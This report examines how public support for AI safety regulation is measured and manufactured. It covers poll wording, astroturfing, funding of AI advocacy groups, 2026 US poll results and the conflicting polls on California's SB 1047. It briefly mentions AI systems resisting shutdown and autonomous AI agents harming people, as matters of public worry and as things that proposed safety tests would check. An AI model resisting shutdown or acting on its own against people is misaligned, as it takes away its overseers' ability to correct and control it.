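# Measuring Public Support for AI Safety Regulation and Detecting Manufactured Support

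## What is public support, and when is a sign of it manufactured?

Public support for AI safety regulation is the extent to which people want binding rules meant to prevent severe harm from the most advanced AI systems. Politicians weigh it when they decide how to vote, and lobbyists cite it to persuade them. In the United States, much of the argument has been about preemption, a federal law that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Parts of the AI industry want such a law, many advocates of stricter rules have fought it, and both camps tell officials that voters agree with them.

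Officials cannot observe public opinion directly, so they infer it from polls, membership figures, petitions, crowds, letters, posts by online influencers and election results. Somebody designed, organised or paid for most of these. A manufactured signal is evidence of public support that gives a false impression of how many people hold a view, how firmly they hold it, or who organised them. A pollster can produce one without faking anything, by asking real, honest people a leading question.

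### Four meanings of "support"

"The public supports AI rules" can mean that people choose the pro-regulation answer when a pollster asks (a stated preference), that they still choose it after hearing the arguments (a considered preference), that they care about it more than about other issues (a priority), or that they will write, march, donate or vote because of it (willingness to act). Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

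Most AI polls measure stated preferences. In October 2026, University of Southern California researchers surveyed 2,980 Americans, and 76% said that the government does too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). This shows which way people lean when asked, but not how many of them had thought about the issue before.

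Survey researchers use the word nonattitude for an answer given on the spot by someone who had no opinion before being asked. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, and *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews the evidence for it. Converse had interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers to policy questions two years apart correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, although the national totals hardly moved. Answers four years apart correlated about as well as answers two years apart, whereas the four-year correlation would be expected to be lower if people were gradually changing their minds.

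Converse's explanation was that each question split the public into people with a fixed view and people who in effect flipped a coin. Suppose 30 people in 100 switch sides on a two-sided question between two interviews. People with fixed views never switch, so all 30 are guessers. Guessers repeat their answer half the time, so another 30 must have done so by luck, which leaves 40 people with a real opinion. At a third interview, the 30 switchers should answer at random, while the answers of the other 70 should correlate with their earlier ones at about 40/70, or 0.57. This kind of prediction fitted the data almost perfectly on a question about the government's role in power and housing, and came close on the other questions.

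Critics blamed the questions. Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews and attributed most of the error to the survey instrument. John Pierce and Douglas Rose argued that attitudes stay stable while answers vary around them. Smith concluded that responses fall on a continuum from firm attitudes to empty answers, with no sharp line between them, but found good evidence that empty answers exist. Some of that evidence comes from split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample get different wordings, so any difference in answers beyond chance is due to the wording. When Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser offered respondents an explicit "don't know", the share who chose it typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points. Without that option, people with no view on safety tests for AI may agree because it is the easiest answer, an example of acquiescence, the tendency to agree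 with a statement whatever it says.

According to Smith, people's answers are more stable when an issue is salient to them and the question is concrete and close to everyday life. Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. A rule requiring labels on deepfakes probably meets those conditions better than a rule about outside audits of AI developers. Still, an unstable answer does not prove that a person feels nothing. In the political scientist John Zaller's well-known model, people pick up messages from political elites, accept some of them, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. Zaller later judged the model sound but conceded that it understated opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may struggle to express in a survey. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026)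 covers a discussion in which Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic campaigns in 2026, described something similar. Mamo said voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

One way to avoid measuring nonattitudes is to inform people about an issue before asking their opinion. The Program for Public Consultation (2024), a research group at the University of Maryland, briefs respondents on a policy option and has them rate strongly stated arguments for and against it before asking for a recommendation. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of 1,202 adults in 2025, experts from each side of the debate checked the briefings and arguments first. Deliberative polls also have people discuss the issue, in person or online. In October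 2025, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's consumer AI law. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from shifts that would have happened anyway.

A considered preference is useful to a legislator who wants to know whether support would survive a fight over a bill, but it is hypothetical, since most voters will never get the briefing. A briefing also cannot correct for a poor sample. The Maryland group drew its 2025 respondents from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who volunteered to take online surveys, usually for small payments. The alternative is a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being selected.

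The remaining two meanings gave different results in the November 2026 midterm elections. Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet in the same elections, Mills reports, the side opposed to data-center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. These results are compatible because a race between candidates makes voters rank dozens of issues, while a ballot measure poses a single question, so voters can act on a view they would never rank first. The 41 contests don't represent the whole country, since they took place where the dispute over data centers had already reached the ballot.

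### AI regulation and AI safety regulation

None of the results so far concerns rules for the most advanced AI systems. The Maryland respondents in 2025 judged proposals on deepfakes, autonomous weapons, and algorithms that make decisions in fields such as health care and banking. Colorado's law covers predictive decision-making software but not generative AI. AI safety regulation is one narrow part of "AI regulation", which includes all of these topics as well as children's safety, jobs and data centers.

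State legislatures have mostly worked on areas of AI regulation other than catastrophic risk. Lawmakers in 34 states introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 2026, more than in any other category of AI legislation, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, which advocates for startups. Only a few states, including California and New York, have set rules specifically for developers of the most advanced models. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reviewed 276 state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 and found that 33 (12%) contained rules aimed specifically at developers or deployers. The institute interprets the 276 laws as a growing consensus among Americans about how to govern AI. That is a stretch, because statutes show what legislators passed rather than what the public supports, and even those 33 laws include rules unrelated to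 catastrophe.

Someone who tells a pollster that the government does too little about AI may be thinking of a child's chatbot or an electricity bill. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe did not reduce their concern about immediate harms, so a person can worry about both.

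Support for AI safety regulation doesn't imply support for other AI regulation either. A voter may want strict testing of the few largest models and regard rules on hiring software as red tape. An official also learns little from voters' agreement that Washington should set the rules, because some of them may want strong federal limits while others mainly want the states to stop legislating. A pollster who wants to know about AI safety regulation has to ask about it by name, as the AI Policy Institute did in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll on mandatory standards for advanced AI.

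### Three questions for every signal

An official can ask of any sign of public support whether the people are real, whether they hold the view attributed to them, and whether the organiser is disclosed. The weak points vary by type of sign.

| Signal | What it can show at best | Are the people real? | Do they hold the view? | Is the organiser disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | Stated or considered preference | Bots and repeat entrants in opt-in panels | Leading wording, acquiescence, nonattitudes | Sponsor's name, exact questions |
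| Member count | A sign-up at some point in the past | Duplicate or dead addresses | One click, perhaps for another cause | Who runs and funds the list |
| Petition | Agreement with a text | Invented or repeated names | Signers who saw only a headline | Who wrote the text |
| Crowd | Willingness to give up time | Inflated head counts | Pay, or pressure from an employer | Who paid for travel and placards |
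| Letters and calls | Willingness to act | Forged senders | Senders who never read the template | Who wrote the template |
| Influencer posts | One person's public statement | Purchased followers | A fee | Who paid, and for which message |
| Votes | A binding choice | Few doubts, given voter rolls | The reason for a vote stays unknown | Campaign-finance filings |

For a poll, much of the checking starts with the topline, the document that gives its exact questions and overall percentages.

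Good answers to all three questions still do not show how many other people agree. A protest by two hundred sincere people behind an honest banner shows only what those two hundred people think. Only a good sample or a vote can provide evidence of what everyone else thinks.

### From spontaneous action to invented people

In politics, "astroturf" means a campaign organised or paid for by a sponsor and presented as the spontaneous action of ordinary citizens. The word is a brand of artificial grass and a pun on "grassroots". Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas seems to have given it this sense in the mid-1980s, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying*.

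Support is least manufactured when a person reads the news and phones a legislator unprompted. Edward Walker, a sociologist who studies the consultants companies hire to mobilise citizens, told Henry Farrell in an interview that this common picture of grassroots politics has always been something of a myth. Effective organising takes money, staff and structure.

In open organising, a group with a public name and a public aim asks people to act, as the campaign group ControlAI does. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the group's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the United Kingdom, and the British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails through its tools for contacting lawmakers and journalists. Even if nobody wrote twice, roughly four in five British subscribers sent nothing.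 The number of emails is a better measure of willingness to act than the number of sign-ups.

Paid recruitment is common. *The Industry Behind Turbotax’s Astroturfing* (Walker, 2014) reports that nearly 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, appear on the client list of at least one consultancy that mobilises the public. Consultants value unexpected allies because lawmakers discount a company's own managers and shareholders as self-interested. Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, opposed a plan to let Americans skip filing a return. It and allied industry groups used consultants to help recruit religious leaders and officials of the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, to repeat the argument that the plan would hurt the disadvantaged. These were real people, and some may well have believed the argument. But the recruitment became public only through ProPublica's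 reporting, which moves the case towards concealed sponsorship.

Working Families for Wal-Mart, from around 2005, almost certainly counts as manufactured support, because the group misrepresented its funding, which came entirely from the retailer. In the most extreme cases, the supporters themselves are fake. According to the Monitor, President Nixon had campaign staff send him fake telegrams of support.

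Walker defines astroturfing more broadly than the definition above, counting any campaign with at least one of three features: heavy incentives to take part, a hidden sponsor behind apparent mass support, or forgery and misrepresentation. These features match the three questions fairly well. Incentives raise doubts about whether people hold the view, hidden sponsors about disclosure, and forgery about whether the people exist.

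Payment alone does not make a campaign astroturf. Unions, charities and churches all pay organisers, and that does not make their members' opinions fake. Walker's advice to consultants is a good way to distinguish legitimate campaigns from astroturf. He tells them to find independent supporters who have their own interest in the cause, and to be open about the client and the funding. A campaign that does both may still misrepresent public opinion. To increase turnout, consultants target people who are already politically active and strongly partisan, so a large number of sincere letters can come from a small section of the public. They also recruit members of racial and ethnic minorities, often as tokens, to make the support look broad.

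### Who is organising, and who is paying

US law draws its own lines on disclosure. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates and must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may campaign on issues and usually need not name its donors. Six organisations, some of which take these forms, play a large part in the contest over what the public wants from AI policy:

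- The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a research group that regularly polls US voters on AI; its founder, Daniel Colson, separately runs a lobbying nonprofit, the AI Policy Network.
- Leading the Future is a super PAC that technology executives and investors fund to promote rapid AI development and lighter regulation, as described in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).
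- Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) offshoot of Leading the Future that advertises for federal instead of state rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.
- Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards through three allied PACs and has taken $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.
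- ControlAI is a nonprofit in the United Kingdom and a 501(c)(4) in the United States that lobbies and campaigns against the building of superintelligence, which it regards as an extinction risk.
- PauseAI is a protest movement, founded by Joep Meindertsma in 2023, that wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems.

Opaque funding exists on both sides of the AI regulation debate. Leading the Future names all its donors but also funds Build American AI, which does not have to name its own. Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, yet it passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors it would not identify, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out. Neither arrangement is astroturf in itself, because a group can campaign under its own name while withholding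 its backers' names. It becomes astroturf when the group also passes off people it recruited as citizens who came forward on their own.

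## What do independent polls find about AI regulation?

Universities and news organisations regularly poll Americans on AI without campaigning for particular rules, and their 2026 results all leaned towards regulating AI or slowing its development. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of US adults, found the widest margin: 86% would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% would not. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% held that view in a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, was that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

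The most detailed figures on regulation itself come from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives topline results from two surveys, four months apart, that asked whether the government had done enough. Balara (2026) reported for Fox News, in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, that 80% of registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Two other polls help with comparisons over time. YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI in the spring, and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from October. Navigator also publishes guidance on political messaging, so it is less detached than the others.

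| Poll | Date and sample | Question (condensed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | Release of 21 October 2026; Americans nationwide | More or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults, probability panel | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
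| Quinnipiac University Poll | Release of 30 September 2026; US adults | Require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if development slows? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same survey | Which of four options on pace comes closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| CBS News | Release of 18 September 2026; Americans nationwide | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it, but do not stop it |
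| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026; 1,320 adults, probability panel | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| Fox News, from Balara | 15–18 May 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put the public interest or innovation first? | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026; Americans nationwide | Is AI advancing too fast or too slowly? | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
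| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026; 1,330 adults, probability panel | Same question as in June–July | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |

### Where the pollsters agree

The size of the majority depends heavily on the question, but opposition is consistently small. Across these polls, only 2% to 12% of respondents said AI was moving too slowly, called it over-regulated, wanted less regulation or opposed safety standards.

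Opposition roughly doubles when a question gives people a reason to hurry. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, 2 in 10 voters preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, while 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 23% wanted companies to build AI quickly even if that led to mistakes. The 19% who chose innovation in Fox's May poll fit the same pattern. All three questions offered only two options, though, so people who would otherwise have said "about right" had to pick one, which probably explains part of the increase.

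Polls also find that Americans who want more regulation have little faith in the government's ability to regulate AI. In a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 67% of people had not too much or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024, and just 5% had a great deal or quite a bit. An undated Fox News poll, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, found that 63% of voters lacked faith in federal regulation. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports this doubt among majorities in every age group and at every level of education.

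Quinnipiac also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts, outside both government and industry, to regulate AI. This may help explain Quinnipiac's 86%, because "independent" safety standards avoid both government and AI companies, which many people distrust. A bill that gave the same job to a federal agency might poll lower.

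Poll results are much less firm on whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, the central question in the preemption fight. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. Only 1% of the same respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little. Many voters may want both levels involved. In Fox's May poll, 51% gave the federal government a great deal of responsibility for AI, and 39% gave state governments the same.

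### Party, age and AI use

Republican majorities lean towards regulation or a slower pace in all of these polls, but the distance between the parties varies a great deal.

| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, September) | 76% | – | 54% |
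| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, 29 May–1 June) | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Public interest before innovation (Balara, May) | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research, October) | 74% | 56% | 61% |

Annenberg's gap is probably wide because its question asks people to grade "the government", which in 2026 meant Donald Trump's administration, so Republicans had a reason to be lenient and Democrats to be harsh. That cannot explain the difference between the two questions on pace, neither of which mentions the government. Between the two polls, Trump pushed back against calls to slow AI development, citing competition with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Republicans may have followed his lead, as Zaller's model would predict. But YouGov and AP-NORC use different panels and wording, and nobody has asked both parties the same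 question about pace before and after Trump spoke.

AI is still less partisan than most issues. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release for its spring survey, reports whether people thought Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said "better". That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight. The figures for small groups are fragile. The release reports that 72% of independents thought the government had done too little, while the August topline for the same survey gives 61%. The difference is probably because the topline counts people who gave no party as independents, and even then the group had only 162 people.

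Polls differ on whether the public prefers either party on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from 22 September 2026, gives the Democrats a significant advantage among voters. Days later, AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% the Republican Party and 39% neither. Citing only one of these polls as evidence of a partisan advantage would hide this disagreement.

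The findings on age conflict more sharply. In Fox's May poll, older voters were more supportive of regulation: 84% of those aged 65 and over called it urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30, and 88% of the older group put the public interest first, compared with 66% of the younger. AP-NORC, according to Fortune, found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. In Annenberg's summer survey, the youngest and oldest groups barely differed on regulation (74% and 70% said "too little"), and people aged 30 to 49 were the least likely to say so (64%).

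Part of the explanation is that worrying about AI is different from wanting the government to act on it. In the same Annenberg survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect the country badly over ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 and over, yet the two groups barely differed on regulation. Fox also interviewed only registered voters, and young people who register are not typical of their age group. A claim that young people do or don't want AI regulated therefore depends on which poll question the speaker cites.

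People who use AI often and people who don't differ far more in their outlook on AI than in their view of regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country and 9% a positive one, while heavy users split evenly, at 29% each. Yet 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little. Even in the small group that expected a "very positive" impact in the spring survey, 43% said "too little". Heavy users may not know much more than other people. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) quotes the Rutgers researcher Ognyanova, who concluded from a survey of 5,154 adults that AI use seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

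### Before and after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, warnings about rogue AI agents set off a public debate, and leaders of some AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. There is little evidence that this news produced the majorities in that month's polls, because most of those majorities already existed.

Annenberg's two surveys both ended before September. The share saying "too little" rose 2.5 points, from 65.4% to 67.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.1 to +7.2, so there may have been no change at all. Annenberg also measured how the 1,241 people who answered both surveys changed their answers, and found a rise of 3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1), just short of statistical significance. Over the same four months, in the first half of 2026, opposition to new data centers nearby rose 12 points, from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain.

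Of these pollsters, only Quinnipiac asked the same question shortly before and after the warnings. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53%. The large shift therefore came in the year before the warnings, when AI use was also growing. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of people who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. But the harm question is about daily life, so someone could become much more afraid of rogue agents without changing their answer.

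Polls also show no jump in the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC found 64% in late September, compared with 71% in a YouGov poll in early May, but the polls' methods differ too much to establish a decline.

The best evidence of a rise in demand for regulation is Navigator's polling, in which the share wanting more rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. The warnings took up only the last of those ten months. The University of Southern California's October figure, 76% for "too little", is eight points above Annenberg's summer result, but the two figures come from different surveys. A modest increase since the summer is plausible. To show that the September news caused a surge, a pollster would need to have asked the same people about regulation in August and again in October.

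Polls about human extinction have a similar problem. In a national poll from April 2025, which the pollsters described in the Cobb County Courier article *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, 56% worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's question is easier to say yes to because it asks what "could potentially" happen, and the 73% includes people who were only somewhat concerned. Some of the 17-point difference may reflect a real rise in concern, but the two polls cannot show how much.

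### Human control, catastrophe and a halt

Most of the figures so far concern AI regulation in general. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, including privacy, jobs, children's safety, medical research and utility bills, but not about catastrophe or loss of control. Respondents most often expected harm to privacy (69%) and children's safety (61%). Annenberg's finding that two-thirds think there is "too little" regulation is therefore weak evidence of demand for AI safety regulation.

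About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. About as many said the same of protecting workers, about half of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could endorse all of them. "Human control" is also broad enough to mean either preventing a runaway system or stopping a hospital from letting software make its decisions.

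When Quinnipiac asked people to choose which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. AI safety regulation can address both, for example by making developers test whether a model would help someone build a weapon and whether it resists shutdown. But a campaigner who cites the 73% worried about human survival as proof that the public fears rogue AI leaves out that a majority worried more about humans misusing it.

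The 86% support for independent safety standards is the closest these polls come to directly measuring support for AI safety regulation, because the question describes a binding requirement on developers. But the question doesn't specify which systems the standards would cover or what they would guard against. The tradeoff it mentions, "even if it slows down AI development," is a benefit to most respondents, since 77% in the same survey chose either slowing down or stopping when asked about pace. A harder test would mention something supporters would be sorry to lose, such as cheaper services or a lead over China.

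Support drops steeply when the proposal is a halt. Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. At least 56% of adults wanted independent standards but did not choose a halt, assuming that everyone in the 30% also backed the standards. CBS News also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it, even though most people in the same poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

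Campaign groups have reported higher figures. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found just under two-thirds of respondents in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. The survey appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Quinnipiac's four options let people who were uneasy about AI choose something other than a halt, and nearly half of the sample did so.

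The public is almost evenly divided on international AI rules, which many advocates of AI safety regulation consider essential. In Fox's May poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, while six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. The same voters agreed by 80% to 19% that the public interest should come first, so their broad agreement on the purpose of regulation did not extend to international coordination.

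In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October, most US voters said that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough, and that they wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). "Risks" can mean deepfakes or extinction, so the result falls somewhere between the two kinds of question.

### What drives support in Germany

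In a survey for the German government, the polling firm forsa asked the same people separately about AI regulation and loss of control. It interviewed a probability sample of 1,506 people aged 14 and over by telephone on 26–28 June 2023. They answered yes or no to whether there should be legal requirements for AI, rated the European Union's planned AI Act as too strict, appropriate or not strict enough, and said how far they agreed that AI would become uncontrollable. People who saw AI as a risk then explained why in their own words. This is a better way to find out whether loss of control is on people's minds than reading them a list, although the category for it also included worries about losing personal freedom.

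Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, used the answers to work out which attitudes go together. They fitted a Bayesian network, a model that draws an arrow between two questions when the answer to one helps predict the answer to the other. They searched by computer for the set of arrows that best fitted the data, penalizing added complexity, and repeated the search on 2,000 random resamples to see which arrows kept appearing. They ruled out some arrows in advance so that the model could not treat opinions about AI as causes of a person's age or politics.

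To rank the influences on a given answer Y, they calculated a Sobol index for each other question X:

$$S_X = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X])}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The index is 0 if knowing someone's answer to X does not change the expected answer to Y, and 1 if it fully determines it. Support for legal requirements depended most strongly on whether people thought existing policy was adequate and on which party they intended to vote for. The first link is not very surprising, since a person who finds the AI Act too lax will nearly always want legal requirements. The link with voting is more informative because it suggests that support for AI rules was already tied to party politics in Germany in 2023. Because the model is based on a single survey, it cannot show whether changing someone's view of the AI Act would change their support for regulation.

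The researchers also dropped respondents with missing answers, and treated "don't know" as missing on any question where fewer than 50 people gave that reply. This removes some of the people most likely to have no real opinion, so attitudes in the model probably look a little more orderly than those of the German public.

Cremaschi and colleagues' review of earlier research from several countries found that younger people were more optimistic about AI and older people more sceptical or fearful. In the United States in 2026, however, Annenberg found that adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group. Either American opinion has changed since the earlier studies or the pattern never held everywhere, so legislators have reason to be wary of relying on age patterns from another country or an earlier year.

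## Why did polls on one California AI bill contradict each other?

Pollsters usually ask Americans about AI regulation in general terms, but in 2024 they asked about a specific bill, California's Senate Bill 1047, at least eight times. Reported support ranged from 28% to 80%.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, and models made by heavily retraining one of them. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, assess before release whether it could cause "critical harm", and eventually pay for a yearly outside audit. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. According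 to an analysis for the California State Assembly, no models this advanced were yet known to exist.

Legislators passed the bill in late August by 48 votes to 16 in one chamber and 30 to 9 in the other, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto letter, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, he objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law that makes large developers publish their safety assessments. Legislators had cut that law's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. An Anthropic official in GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) called Illinois's the strongest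 AI safety bill.

### Six results on one bill

The bill's supporters polled first. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found 77% support in May, and The American Prospect reports that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned a May poll with that result. The center co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside group that helps shape and promote a bill. AIPI polled on 9 July and published a follow-up, *Poll*, in August. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gives the questions and percentages from the July poll. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, used the polling firm Bold Decision, whose partner Rosenblatt (2024) reported more opponents than supporters in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

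Two more polls came in September. YouGov surveyed voters nationwide for Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill (*Registered Voter Omnibus*, 2024). AIPI wrote the other with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI, and announced it in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Interviews (2024) | Poll | Sample | Support | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
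|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research | 800 likely voters, California | 77% | – | – | – |
| 9 July | AIPI, from Future of Life Institute | 1,000 voters, California | 59% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 voters, California | 65% | 25% | 10% | 72% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, from Rosenblatt | 1,005 likely voters, California | 28% | 46% | 26% | 38% |
| 11–13 September | YouGov | 1,136 registered voters, nationwide | 78% | 12% | 10% | 87% |
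| 13–14 September | AIPI and Dean Ball | 1,018 likely voters, California | 62% | 25% | 13% | 71% |

The last column leaves out everyone who was neutral or unsure. By that measure, the three AIPI polls, including the joint one, had almost identical results, even though their headline support ranged from 59% to 65%. The Chamber's result is still far from all the others.

### What respondents read

| | AIPI, July | Bold Decision, August | YouGov, September | AIPI and Ball, September |
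|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Requires safety tests; makes developers liable for catastrophic harm if they neglected precautions | Creates a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" | Requires tests before release, and safeguards if a system could cause catastrophic harm | Requires safety protocols, audits and certification; creates a state board |
| Who bears the burden | "companies that develop advanced AI" | "small startup companies", facing fines of tens of millions of dollars | California companies building the most powerful systems, answerable to the attorney general | Developers of large AI models, whom the attorney general could sue |
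| Case for | Future models could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Not labelled as an argument, but the description lists a disrupted financial system, a dead power grid and biological weapons | Future models could aid cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Case against | Harm to innovation, red tape, companies leaving, small and open-source developers hit hardest; supporters are "fear mongering" | Companies leaving and taking investment and jobs with them | None | Power concentrating in the AI industry; harm to open-source AI |
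| Published question just before | None | One on California's lead in AI, citing $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million new jobs | None | None |

The argument that companies would leave California can't explain the gap by itself, because AIPI's July respondents read it too and still backed the bill by 59% to 20%. Bold Decision didn't tell its respondents the bill's purpose. Its question didn't include the word "safety" or mention any harm the bill was meant to prevent. Respondents read only about an agency, fines and departing companies, just after thinking about 11 million jobs.

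The Chamber's least accurate claim was about who would pay. The main rules applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for a single model. The one exception was that the July text also covered anyone who retrained such a model with 3×10^25 operations, whatever the cost, though legislators later added a $10 million floor. But that many operations is nearly a third of the computing power in the main threshold, well beyond what "small startup" suggests to most people.

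The Chamber was right about the size of the fines. The July text allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. But the fines were for breaking the statute, not for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats". The new state body could issue guidance, which developers had to consider.

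The questions written by the bill's supporters also left things out. AIPI's July wording tied liability to catastrophic harm, although the bill at the time allowed a fine for any violation. YouGov didn't tell respondents about audits or a new board, and it said the bill applied to "California companies", when it would have reached any developer doing business in the state. None of the four questions mentioned the $100 million threshold, which best answers the worry about startups.

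### How the Chamber released and defended its result

Bold Decision finished interviewing on 12 August. The result appeared in Politico's California newsletter about two weeks later, just before the final floor votes. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber did not publish the full results at first and posted them later that day without announcing it. By then, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely had obtained and published the question.

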